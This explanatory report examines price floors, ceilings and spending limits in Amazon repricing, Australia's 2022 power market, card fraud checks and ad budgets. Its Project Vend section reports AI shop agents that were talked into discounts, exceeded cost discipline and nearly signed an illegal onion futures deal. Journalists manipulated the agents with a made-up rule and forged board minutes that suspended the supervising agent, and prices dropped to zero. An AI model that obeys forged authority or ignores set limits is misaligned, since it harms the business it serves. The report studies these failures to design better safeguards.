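Many Amazon sellers use repricing programs, which automatically adjust their prices to follow competitors. In April 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the pattern by watching the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied the price by:

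0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Each rule made some sense alone. The first kept profnath slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook used the second because it didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one, so it had to charge more. Together, the rules raised the price by about 27% a round. The table shows what happens if bordeebook starts at $100.

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
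|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99.83 | $126.84 |
| 3 | $160.62 | $204.08 |
| 6 | $327.79 | $416.48 |
| 7 | $415.77 | $528.28 |
| 20 | $9,148 | $11,623 |
| 52 | $18.4 million | $23.4 million |

A $500 ceiling in bordeebook's program would have stopped the rise in the seventh round, after about a week. A ceiling on either seller's price would have been enough. If profnath had set the $500 ceiling instead, its price would have stopped at $500 and bordeebook's at about $635. The actual price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed, to $134.97.

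This mistake probably cost the sellers very little, since a price that is far too high only loses sales. Sellers need a floor more urgently than a ceiling, because a price that is far too low can empty a warehouse in an hour. A program that buys, like the bicycle workshop's, has more urgent need of a ceiling.

### One-penny prices in December 2014

RepricerExpress was a repricing program from a company in Derry, Northern Ireland. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday 12 December 2014, it cut the prices of many items on Amazon's UK site to as little as one penny. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* cites an estimate by Feedvisor, a competitor, that the cuts affected about 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million items, whether or not they sold.

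According to Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?*, the program was never supposed to go below the minimum price that the seller had entered, but it somehow ignored this safeguard. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes the fault as a self-reinforcing loop, which could explain why prices fell but not why they fell below the minimum. Three days later, Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that the cause was still unclear. Whatever the cause, the same program was responsible for both setting prices and applying the minimum, so it could send bad prices to Amazon without applying the minimum.

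Amazon had a second set of checks, which looked for suspiciously low and high prices, but sellers could opt out of all of them with one setting. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* quotes RepricerExpress's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, urging sellers not to turn off Amazon's pricing alerts, which suggests that some had. A week earlier, Amazon had told sellers that it would end the blanket opt-out on 14 January 2015. Sellers would then have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product or accept Amazon's default rules, under which it would deactivate a listing with a suspect price.

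RepricerExpress stopped sending new wrong prices within about an hour, but the old ones stayed on Amazon until somebody replaced them. The company was still restoring the original prices at 11:08 p.m. and reported early on Saturday that the work was largely complete. In the bound C + r × d, the delay d runs until the last wrong price is gone, which can be hours after an engineer has fixed the program.

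Amazon said it cancelled the vast majority of the orders and did not charge sellers for the cancellations. The remaining losses fell mostly on sellers who used Fulfilment by Amazon, in which Amazon stores and ships the stock, because some of their goods left the warehouse before they knew of the problem. Sellers who shipped their own goods could cancel an order when they saw the price. The games retailer Go2Games told Channel 4 News that customers had paid £146.59 for £10,990.78 of its goods that had already shipped. Another seller estimated that customers had placed 1,600 orders and that Amazon had marked £30,000 of stock as dispatched, according to MCV's *Amazon sellers hit by 1p sales glitch*.

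Amazon told these sellers to ask the software company about compensation. When EcommerceBytes asked Doherty whether sellers would bear the whole loss on shipped orders, he said he did not have immediate answers to every question. City A.M.'s *Amazon glitch sparks outrage as thousands of products sold for 1p* reported that a group of sellers hired a lawyer. Some customers left one-star reviews because their orders were cancelled. Even so, these sellers got much more help than Knight Capital got from the New York Stock Exchange, because a sale is easier to cancel when the buyer has not yet received the goods.

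### Two floors that disagree

Setting a minimum price at Amazon as well as in the repricing program would protect a seller against a failure like the one in 2014. *Potential pricing errors*, a help page from Repricer.com, explains that sellers can enter a minimum and maximum price at Amazon for each product. If a program sends a price outside that range, Amazon deactivates the listing until the seller corrects it.

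Another repricing company, Aura, advises against storing limits at Amazon, because they can clash with the limits set in Aura's program. Suppose a seller's floor is £10 in both places. The supplier's price falls, so the seller lowers the floor in the repricing program to £8 but forgets the one at Amazon. The program then offers the item at £9, which is profitable, and Amazon takes the listing down. The seller loses every sale to this false decline until somebody notices.

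Aura's advice avoids that problem but leaves the seller with only one floor, which is inside the program that might fail. It would be better to set the floor at Amazon somewhat lower, at £6 for example, so that it catches only large errors and rarely needs changing. Setting limits for a large catalogue still takes a lot of work. One reader of ChannelX (2014) thought going through thousands of listings by hand would take weeks, though a bulk upload might be quicker.

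Bad data can also let a program sell below the intended minimum even when its price floor works as designed. In *Fba items having postage charges added to price*, a thread on Amazon's seller forum, one seller reported more than 300 sales in which £6 items went for as little as 67p. The seller said Amazon's data feed had wrongly added a postage charge, which the repricing program then subtracted from the price. If a program applies its floor to the total of price and postage, a false £4.49 postage charge lets it cut a £6 item to £1.51, because the total is still £6. A second floor on the item price alone would block that cut.

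### Project Vend

Customers can argue with an AI agent about its prices, which they can't do with a repricing program that follows a formula. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic set this up with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the chat app Slack.

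Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money in this first phase. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without any research, some of them below cost. A large purchase of cubes led to the shop's steepest loss. Customers also talked Claudius into discount codes and free goods. After one employee questioned the 25% staff discount, given that almost every customer was on the staff, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

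*Project Vend* (2025) describes several checks on prices that Anthropic added in the second phase, when it also switched to newer versions of Claude. The inventory system always showed Claudius what each item had cost. Before quoting a price for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set a minimum for Claudius's prices with the instruction "No pricing under 50% margin."

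Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the most effective changes, which is plausible because an agent can't avoid selling below cost if it doesn't know the cost. But the models, tools and instructions all changed, and employees were tiring of haggling, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one check.

Seymour, the chief executive, helped less. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A minimum margin of 50% means charging at least twice the cost, so the floor for a cube that cost $40 would be $80. If the shop sells the cube for $80 and then refunds the $80, it loses $40 without breaking the rule. The floor should apply to the money the shop keeps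 after refunds and credits.

The agents also nearly made a deal that a minimum price on shop goods would not have prevented. They were ready to fix the January price of 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. The shop would have owed $540 if the price had reached $2 a pound. The deal fell through when an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures.

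Seymour's margin rule was an instruction to a language model, so a persuasive customer could get round it. In November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern described the tests in an account republished by To Vima, a Greek newspaper. In the first version, a journalist cited a made-up company rule and Claudius cut every price to zero. The second version, which had a newer model and Seymour, refused to lower prices for a while. Then a reporter presented forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's authority. Both agents accepted the minutes, and all prices returned to zero.

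A hard floor in the checkout system that rejected any price below cost would have worked despite the forged minutes. Anthropic would have had to prevent the agents from changing the floor, because Claudius could change checkout prices.

Newer agents may be harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June 2026 that humans probably couldn't do much better at running the vending machine, though he was describing his own company's product. In a test by about 25 Fortune journalists, an Andon Labs agent rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead. But the editor who forged it wanted a request approved, not a lower price, so this is only indirect evidence about price floors.

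### Australia's power market in June 2022

Unlike a shop's price floor, which mostly affects that shop, a price ceiling on a whole market affects every supplier. If costs rise above the ceiling, suppliers have a reason to stop selling. Australia's National Electricity Market, which serves the country's eastern and southern states, had this problem in June 2022.

Generators in this market offer electricity at a price, and the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand. Every generator whose offer is accepted receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer. If AEMO needs three plants that offered electricity at A$50, A$80 and A$200 per megawatt-hour, each receives A$200.

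The market has two price ceilings. The ordinary one was A$15,100 per megawatt-hour, high enough to reward plants that run for only a few hours a year. The lower one was A$300 and applied only after a sustained period of very high prices. For each region, AEMO adds up the five-minute prices of the past seven days, and the lower ceiling takes effect when the sum exceeds the cumulative price threshold, which Flow Power's *Energy market wrap June 2022* (2022) gives as A$1,359,100.

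7 days × 24 hours × 12 prices an hour = 2,016 prices

A$1,359,100 ÷ 2,016 ≈ A$674 on average

A$1,359,100 ÷ A$15,100 ≈ 90 prices, or 7.5 hours at the ordinary ceiling

Suppose electricity has cost A$100 all week, so the sum is A$201,600. If the price then jumps to A$15,100, each new price replaces an old one of A$100 and raises the sum by A$15,000. The sum crosses the threshold after 78 prices, or six and a half hours. A short spike therefore won't push the sum over the threshold, but a long run of moderately high prices can, even if the price never reaches A$15,100.

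Queensland crossed the threshold at 6:50 p.m. on Sunday 12 June, according to the Australian Energy Council (2022), an industry body. By 14 June, AEMO had also applied the A$300 cap in New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia.

Fuel had become so expensive that some plants would lose money at A$300. AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics report for Q2 2022* (2022) puts the average wholesale price of gas that quarter at A$28.40 per gigajoule, up from A$8.20 a year earlier. Some gas markets had reached their own emergency price cap of A$40. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical plant that burns 10 gigajoules of gas for each megawatt-hour. The last column uses the later, higher cap.

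| Gas price per gigajoule | Fuel cost per megawatt-hour | Left over at A$300 | Left over at A$600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$8.20 (average, second quarter of 2021) | A$82 | A$218 | A$518 |
| A$28.40 (average, second quarter of 2022) | A$284 | A$16 | A$316 |
| A$40 (emergency gas ceiling) | A$400 | −A$100 | A$200 |

Under the two emergency ceilings, a plant like this one could pay the highest permitted price for gas and then have to sell its electricity for less than the gas had cost. AEMO's *Administered Price Caps* (2022) notes that a scheme existed to compensate generators affected by the cap. But a generator that relied on it had to run at a loss first and claim afterwards.

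Generators began offering much less electricity on 10 June, before the cap took effect, and AEMO had to order some plants to run. AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* describes noticeable changes in their bids that day, as the seven-day sum neared the threshold in some regions. The drop in supply resembles the magnet effect in share markets, because it raises prices and brings the threshold closer. The shortage also had other causes. Winter demand was high, plants were out of service (including about 3 gigawatts of coal plant for unplanned maintenance), and AEMO's chief executive, Daniel Westerman, also blamed problems with coal and gas supplies, according to PV Tech's *AEMO suspends wholesale power market amidst generation capacity collapse* (2022).

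By 14 June, AEMO was directing 5 gigawatts of generation, according to PV Tech's *AEMO removes suspension, restores wholesale power markets in all Australian regions* (2022). The next day, AEMO suspended the market in every region because it could no longer keep the market running and also guarantee a secure supply, according to Ashurst's *Australian electricity and gas markets* (2022). The suspension lasted until 24 June.

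During the suspension, AEMO took its prices from a schedule based on prices four weeks earlier, with a maximum of A$300 (AEMO, *Market suspension FAQs June 2022*, 2022). This also brought down the seven-day sum. After a full week at A$300 or less, the sum could be no more than 2,016 × A$300 = A$604,800, less than half the threshold.

The Australian Energy Council argued that the market had performed "remarkably well" until 12 June, with no customer losing power. The council represents generators and retailers, and generators earn more without a cap, but its account fits the cost figures. It also pointed out that the shortage was of energy, not capacity. Many plants could run but didn't have enough fuel to run all the time, which gave their owners another reason not to burn it at a capped price.

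The A$300 figure was about 20 years old and came from the cost of running turbines on diesel, according to a reader's comment on WattClarity's *AEMO releases report on Market Suspension during June 2022* (2022). The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules, doubled the cap to A$600 from 1 December 2022. A$600 covers the fuel cost of the plant in the table until gas reaches A$60 per gigajoule. Customers pay for the higher cap, because prices can go twice as high in the next emergency.

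### Where the number comes from

The A$300 cap and Seymour's 50% margin were both based on cost. Such a limit is easy to interpret, because a seller that charges less than cost loses money on the sale, but it becomes outdated when the cost changes unless a program recalculates it. A power cap could follow the price of gas, for example at A$100 plus ten times the gas price per gigajoule. That would have been A$182 in the second quarter of 2021 and A$384 a year later. This cap would still need a fixed maximum, because it would protect consumers least when fuel is most expensive and any error in the gas price would also make the cap wrong.

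Recent prices are easier to obtain, and a limit based on them updates automatically. SellerEngine, which sells software to Amazon merchants, says that Amazon's price alerts in 2015 compared a price with the listing's own history. The workshop's test, which blocks anything above twice the median of the last ten prices, would have stopped the fly book in the third round, at $204, if the price had previously been steady at $100. Such a test can't catch a slow rise, and earlier pricing errors can distort it. If the last ten prices of a £20 item were all one penny, the median is one penny, and the test blocks the return to £20. The history therefore has to exclude prices that were later corrected.

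The third choice is an outside reference, such as another shop's price. Used copies of the fly book cost $35.54, and a ceiling of five times that, about $178, would also have stopped the third round. Amazon gives sellers reference prices to help them find errors, but an outside price can be misleading if it is out of date or belongs to a different product. It also has to be independent of the price it is checking, which was not the case in 2011, when each bookseller used the other's price as its reference.

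Whichever source a firm uses, it can store the input alongside the limit and have a program alert it when the input has moved by, say, 25%. Gas prices in eastern Australia more than tripled in a year, so an alert tied to fuel costs would have given the market's rule-makers some warning that the A$300 limit was becoming too low.

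## Velocity checks and fraud scores in card payments

A bank that issues payment cards usually doesn't know what the customer is buying, so it can't set a floor or ceiling on prices. But it knows the amount, the time, the shop and often the device, so it can check how fast money is being spent on a card and how far a payment departs from the customer's habits. Nearly all card payments are legitimate, so even a check that wrongly blocks only a small share of them can block far more legitimate payments than fraudulent ones.

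### Four chances to refuse a payment

Suppose the bicycle workshop pays an online supplier $180 by card for tyres. The supplier, as the merchant, sees the basket and the delivery address, and can refuse a suspicious order before sending anything to a bank.

If the supplier accepts the order, it sends a request to its acquirer, the company that processes card payments for merchants. The acquirer can refuse if, for example, it has suspended the supplier's account. Otherwise the request goes to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which can also block it or attach a risk score.

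The network passes the request to the issuer, the bank that gave the workshop its card. The issuer makes the main decision. It checks that the card is active and has enough credit, then applies its velocity limits and fraud checks. It sends its answer back by the same route, usually within seconds. If the issuer's system is down, the network can respond on its behalf within limits the issuer chose beforehand. This is a compromise between failing open and failing closed.

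An approval reserves $180 of the workshop's credit, but the money moves later. With a $1,000 credit limit and $600 already charged, the workshop now has $220 left. Similarly, a broker has to count unfilled orders towards a customer's threshold because they commit money before it moves.

### Velocity rules

Suppose an issuer sets two velocity limits on each card: at most four online payments in any ten minutes, and at most $500 in any 24 hours, counting only approved payments. A thief has copied the number of a card whose owner bought a train ticket that morning. In the table, the count and the total include the payment under review.

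| Time | Payment | Count in ten minutes | Total in 24 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:10 a.m. | $60 train ticket (the owner) | 1 | $60 | Approved |
| 2:00 p.m. | $1 donation | 1 | $61 | Approved |
| 2:02 p.m. | $120 gift card | 2 | $181 | Approved |
| 2:05 p.m. | $120 gift card | 3 | $301 | Approved |
| 2:07 p.m. | $120 gift card | 4 | $421 | Approved |
| 2:09 p.m. | $70 gift card | 5 | $491 | Declined: too many payments |
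| 2:13 p.m. | $120 gift card | 3 | $541 | Declined: total too high |

The thief steals $361. With only the rule on the count, the thief could make four $120 payments every ten minutes, or $2,880 an hour. With only the rule on the total, the 2:09 payment would have gone through.

Both periods are sliding windows that always end at the present moment. A limit of $500 per calendar day would be easier to program, but a thief could spend $500 at 11:55 p.m. and another $500 ten minutes later.

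Issuers can apply stricter rules to some types of merchant, which they recognise by a four-digit code for the line of business. Gift cards are easy to resell, so an issuer might allow only $200 a day at gift card shops. That would have cut the loss to $191, made up of the donation, one $120 gift card and the $70 one. But a supermarket that sells gift cards has a grocery code, so the rule wouldn't cover gift cards bought there.

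A rule for each card won't catch a thief who tries 200 stolen numbers once each. A merchant can catch this by counting cards per device, for example by refusing a fourth card from the same device within an hour. Merchants' locations can also help reveal fraud. If a card is used in a shop in Lisbon and an hour later in one in Warsaw, the owner probably didn't make both purchases. This test doesn't work for online payments, since a customer in Lisbon can buy from a Warsaw shop without leaving home.

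### From a fraud score to a decision

A velocity limit that suits most customers will still block someone furnishing a new flat. A fraud score takes more information into account. Issuers train a statistical model on past payments, some of which customers later reported as fraud, to estimate the chance that a new payment is fraudulent.

As a simplified example, suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 999. A payment comes from a device the customer has never used, which is ten times as common among fraudulent payments as among good ones. It also comes from a new country, which is eight times as common among fraudulent payments. Multiplying the odds by ten and by eight gives 80 to 999, or a 7.4% chance of fraud. This treats the two signals as independent, but an honest traveller using a hotel computer would produce both, so 7.4% is probably too high. A model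 trained on enough payments can learn how such signals overlap.

European law prescribes some of the inputs to fraud scores. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers strong authentication, in which customers prove who they are in two different ways, such as a password and a fingerprint. A provider that wants to skip this step for a low-risk online payment must score the payment using at least the customer's spending patterns, the payment history of its customers and, in some cases, the locations of the payer and payee. It cannot skip the step if it finds certain warning signs, such as malware or an abnormal location.

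The issuer then approves the payment, declines it or asks the customer to authenticate. Suppose the payment is for $200 and the issuer bears any fraud loss. Suppose also that asking for authentication costs $1 in lost business and annoyance, that one thief in ten passes it, and that declining a legitimate payment costs $10.

| Action | Cost if the payment is good | Average cost if it is fraudulent | Average cost at a 7.4% chance of fraud |
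|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | $0 | $200 | $14.80 |
| Ask | $1 | $20 | $2.41 |
| Decline | $10 | $0 | $9.26 |

With these costs, the issuer should approve the payment if the chance of fraud is below about 0.55%, decline it if the chance is above about 31%, and ask the customer to authenticate in between. If it couldn't ask, it would have to decline payments above 4.8%, so authentication saves many good payments. For a $20 payment, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above about 5%, which is the main argument for exempting small payments.

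### Why most blocked payments are good ones

Suppose a check catches 90% of fraud and wrongly blocks 1% of good payments. The table shows the results for a million payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Good | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 blocked payments, or about 8%, are fraudulent. The check blocks about 11 honest customers for each fraud it stops, because good payments outnumber frauds 999 to 1.

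Catching more fraud barely changes the share of blocks that are correct. Even if the check caught every fraud, that share would be 9%. Reducing the share of good payments blocked from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

A check can be worth having even if 92% of the payments it blocks are legitimate. If the average fraud is $200, blocking 900 frauds saves $180,000. At $10 each, the 9,990 false declines cost $99,900. The check pays for itself as long as a false decline costs less than about $18. That cost is hard to measure. The merchant who loses the sale bears much of it, while the issuer often bears the fraud loss. An issuer that looks only at its own costs will therefore block more payments than merchants would like.

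### What regulators measure

The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts fraud at about 0.002% of the value of all payments in the European Economic Area in 2024. Total fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Card fraud rose 4% to €1.3 billion, and credit transfer fraud rose 24% to €2.5 billion, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

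Cards have a much higher fraud rate than payments as a whole. In the first half of 2023 it was 0.031% of the value of card payments, up from 0.026% a year earlier, according to nocash.ro's *ECB* (2024). At 0.031%, the check in the example would catch 279 frauds per million payments and block almost 10,000 good ones, so fewer than 3% of its blocks would be correct. (This comparison is rough, because the official rate is a share of value and not of the number of payments.)

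The European Banking Authority found that strong authentication still works well against the fraud it was designed for, especially on cards. But in a growing share of fraud, the criminal manipulates the real customer into making the payment, so identity checks don't stop it. In Ireland, where fraudulent payments of all kinds rose 27.2% in 2025, customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in losses, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

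The European rules do much less to measure false declines. To use the exemptions, a provider must record the value of fraud, the average size of payments and how often it used each exemption, but not how many good payments it refused. If a provider with an official fraud rate of 0.0600% refused an extra 1% of good payments, the rate would rise only to about 0.0606%, because the total value of payments would be slightly lower. Regulators can therefore use these figures to spot checks that are too loose, but not checks that are too strict.

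### Limits written into European law

The regulation has applied since September 2019. Electronic payments in the EU normally require strong authentication, but small payments within these limits are exempt.

| | Contactless payment in a shop | Online payment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum per payment | €50 | €30 |
| Running total since the last authentication | €150 | €100 |
| Or number of payments since then | Five | Five |

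A payment is exempt from the PIN if it is within the maximum and within either the running total or the count. Someone who taps a card for €3 coffees would have to enter a PIN after five coffees under the count, but only after about 50 under the running total. A thief who always spends the full €50 can take €250 under the count and €200 under the running total. The running total includes only earlier payments, so after three payments it is exactly €150 and a fourth is still exempt.

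Providers with little fraud can also exempt larger online payments that they score as low-risk. The European Union ties the maximum exempt amount to the provider's measured fraud rate.

| Largest exempt online payment | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of fraudulent online payments over 90 days by the value of all its online payments of the same type. Fraud counts even if the provider recovers the money. Suppose a provider handles €200 million of online card payments in a quarter and €100,000 of them are fraudulent. Its rate is 0.05%, so it can exempt payments up to €250. If fraud rises to €140,000, the rate is 0.07% and the provider must tell its regulator at once. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%,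 it can exempt payments only up to €100. It can return to €250 after one quarter at or below 0.06%.

This limit tightens as the danger grows, unlike a trading halt tied to recent volatility. But the provider can keep the higher limit for six months while fraud is rising, and customers may take weeks to notice and report it.

The calculation also combines authenticated and exempt payments, which can hide a high fraud rate on the exempt ones. Suppose €180 million of the provider's payments are authenticated, with €18,000 of fraud, and €20 million are exempt, with €80,000 of fraud. The overall rate is 0.049%, within the €250 tier, even though the rate on exempt payments is 0.4%, or 40 times the rate on authenticated ones. A&O Shearman notes that fraudulent card payments are far more numerous than other kinds of fraudulent payment, which suggests that fraudsters may be exploiting the exemptions.

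### The successor law

The EU was close to adopting a new Payment Services Regulation in early December 2026. The Council, which represents member governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament was due to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after entering into force (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

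The amounts in the tables could then change. According to A&L Goodbody's *PSD3 and PSR*, new technical standards will replace the 2018 ones and may set different thresholds for consumers and businesses.

The text from the Council of the EU also gives customers the right to set their own limits, per payment or for a period. The bank must refuse any payment over the limit, and it can't change the limit on its own. If a customer raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours, and the bank must immediately notify the customer of the request. Customers can shorten the delay or opt out of it, but that change also takes effect only after four hours.

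The delay helps protect customers from fraudsters who talk them into raising a limit. Customers can still raise the limit over a day, but during a phone call it is a hard limit even for them. However, an honest customer who needs to make a large payment immediately may have to wait.

Banks would also have to check each payment for fraud before executing it. If a bank couldn't show that both it and the receiving bank had checked the payment, it would have to refund the customer, unless the customer had acted fraudulently. That gives banks another reason to check thoroughly, and the refund rule doesn't penalise false declines.

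### The end of Britain's £100 contactless limit

Britain kept the EU's contactless exemption after Brexit but raised the limits. From October 2021, a contactless payment could be up to £100. A customer had to enter a PIN after a running total of £300 or five payments in a row, according to the law firm Linklaters. Under the five-payment limit, a thief could take at most £500 before needing the PIN.

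The Financial Conduct Authority removed all three limits on 19 March 2026, and banks with strong fraud controls can now set their own. The regulator argued that this would let banks respond to inflation, customers' habits and better technology, according to Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*. It also expected the change to encourage firms to improve their fraud prevention (Lewis Silkin, 2025). Phone wallets already allowed larger payments because the phone checks the owner's face, fingerprint or passcode.

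The main argument against raising the limit is that a stolen card becomes more valuable to a thief. Banks still have to refund unauthorised payments, but the customer has to notice them first and may be short of money in the meantime. Having to enter a PIN can also be a useful interruption for someone who struggles to control spending. In its guidance, the regulator tells firms to consider vulnerable customers and offer personal limits, according to Lewis Silkin (2026).

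Little changed at first, as most of the providers that MoneySavingExpert (2026) asked had no immediate plans to allow contactless payments above £100. Like the US market access rule, the new approach lets each firm set its own limit. But a bank that sets its contactless limit too high has to refund the resulting fraud, while the benefit of slightly faster payments goes mostly to customers and shops. Banks therefore have less incentive to set loose limits than trading desks do.

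### Company cards

Firms use the same authorisation system to limit what their employees can buy. The workshop could ask its issuer for a card that works only at bicycle shops and parts suppliers, for up to $250 a payment and $1,000 a day, until the end of the month. Some issuers also offer virtual cards, which are card numbers for online use that a firm can restrict to one supplier or one payment.

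The issuer enforces these limits on its own systems, so they are hard limits unless the workshop's purchasing program can log in and change them.

An employee can get round a per-payment cap by splitting a $600 purchase into three payments of $200, but the daily cap would still count all three. The restriction on merchants is weaker, because the code describes the shop and not the goods. A bicycle shop might also sell televisions, and a large online marketplace may use one code for almost everything it sells. If the workshop allows the marketplace so that employees can buy brake cables, they can also use the card to buy headphones there.

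The final charge can also differ from the amount the issuer approved. A hotel may reserve $200 and later charge $260 because the guest used the minibar. A firm that needs an absolute ceiling should therefore set the card's limit somewhat below that ceiling.

### When the buyer is software

These checks rely on the habits of human buyers. A person usually pays from a familiar phone or computer, makes a few purchases a day, sleeps at night and can answer a question from the bank. A program might buy parts from 12 suppliers in two minutes at 3 a.m., from a server in a data centre. The issuer in the earlier example would decline the fifth payment, and the fraud score might rise well before that, because thieves who use stolen card numbers also work quickly and use software.

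The issuer could give the program its own card and judge each payment against the program's history. That would reduce false declines but do little to catch the program's own mistakes. When the workshop's program resends its $200 tyre order every four seconds, each payment goes to the usual supplier from the usual server, and only the pace is abnormal. The $500 limit in the velocity example would stop the loop after two payments, but a model trained to detect theft might give every payment a low score.

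Asking the customer to authenticate also works less well. A program that can read the texted code can pass the check without anyone knowing about the payment; otherwise, the purchase waits until somebody answers. Under the EU's exemption for small online payments, an agent that makes 100 purchases of €2 a day would need a person more than a dozen times a day if its bank uses the count of five, but only about twice if the bank uses the running total of €100. A business may be able to avoid this, because the regulation also exempts dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators accept as equally secure.

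Refunds depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, which is harder to establish when software makes it. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues explain in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that US rules on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts define an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority. It is not settled whether giving an AI agent access to an account authorises the payments it makes, or what happens when the agent disobeys its instructions. If a consumer asks an agent for four tyres and it buys 40, the bank sees a payment from software that the consumer willingly allowed to use the account, and the consumer may have no right to a refund.

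## Daily budgets, bid caps and overspending in online advertising

Advertisers, unlike cardholders, usually want to spend up to their limit. A firm with an advertising budget of $50 a day hopes to use all of it, at good prices and when customers are looking. Its software bids in many thousands of auctions a day, mostly for sums too small for anyone to check. On platforms such as Google and Meta, the company selling the ad space often also runs the auctions, places the bids and enforces the advertiser's limits.

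### Three limits on one campaign

Chen (2025) describes LinkedIn's ad auction in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*. When a member logs in, LinkedIn finds the campaigns that target people like that member and enters them in an auction for the available ad slots. It ranks them by bid and quality, which is often the estimated chance of a click. An ad with a 3% chance of a click and a bid of $1 per click is worth 3 cents to LinkedIn each time it appears, so it beats an ad with a 1% chance and a bid of $2, which is worth 2 cents.

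Suppose the bicycle workshop advertises its repairs with a bid cap of $2 a click, a daily budget of $50 and a total of $1,000 for the campaign. The bid cap is a price ceiling, and the daily budget is an aggregate cap that allows 25 clicks at $2 each. Without the bid cap, the program could spend the whole $50 on one click. If the ads keep attracting people who never bring in a bicycle, the campaign total stops the spending after 20 days at $50 a day.

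Some platforms check an advertiser's limits against each other. OpenAI's *Daily budgets*, a help page for companies that advertise in ChatGPT, explains that an advertiser with fixed bids can't set a daily budget below its highest bid. A bid of $250.50 therefore rules out a daily budget of $250.

### Entering fewer auctions or lowering every bid

If the workshop bids its full $2 in every auction, it may run out of money by mid-morning and miss cheaper clicks in the afternoon. Meta lets advertisers choose to bid this way, and its *Pacing and Scheduling* calls the option accelerated delivery and suggests it for flash sales and live events. Other campaigns need pacing, which makes the budget last for its whole period.

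A program can pace its spending by throttling, which means entering only some of the auctions but bidding its full value in those. It can instead enter every auction and bid less than its full value, which is Meta's default method. The table compares the two methods in four second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the highest rival bid.

| Value of the click | Highest rival bid | Result of a full bid | Result of a half bid |
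|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $0.40 | Wins, pays $0.40 | Wins, pays $0.40 |
| $2.00 | $1.60 | Wins, pays $1.60 | Loses |
| $1.00 | $0.40 | Wins, pays $0.40 | Wins, pays $0.40 |
| $1.00 | $0.80 | Wins, pays $0.80 | Loses |
| Total | | $6.00 of clicks for $3.20 | $3.00 of clicks for $0.80 |

A program that entered each auction with a 25% chance would also spend $0.80 on average, but would get clicks worth only $1.50. Halving the bids gets twice as much value because it drops the two auctions in which a click costs the most relative to its value.

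Throttling is still useful. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamic Budget Throttling in Repeated Second-Price Auctions* that some advertisers don't let a platform change their bids. Throttling also helps an advertiser explore a new group of customers. An advertiser with a small budget might never win there with lowered bids, but an occasional full bid would show what those customers are worth.

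They also proved that a throttling program can do better than a coin toss by learning which auctions are good value. If values and rival bids follow stable random patterns, though, it generally does worse than lowering bids, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of auctions. If values can change arbitrarily while rival bids stay random, throttling is close to the best possible method in the long run. The platform may prefer throttling, because earlier work that they cite found that it can earn the platform more under certain assumptions.

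### The adaptive pacing rule

A program has to decide how far to lower its bids without knowing what later auctions will bring. Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur proposed a simple rule in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*. It uses a number m, which rises when the budget is running out too quickly:

bid = value ÷ (1 + m)

new m = m + step × (last payment − target payment)

The target is the budget divided by the expected number of auctions, so a $5,000 budget for 10,000 auctions gives a target of $0.50 per auction. The step is a small number that sets how quickly the program reacts.

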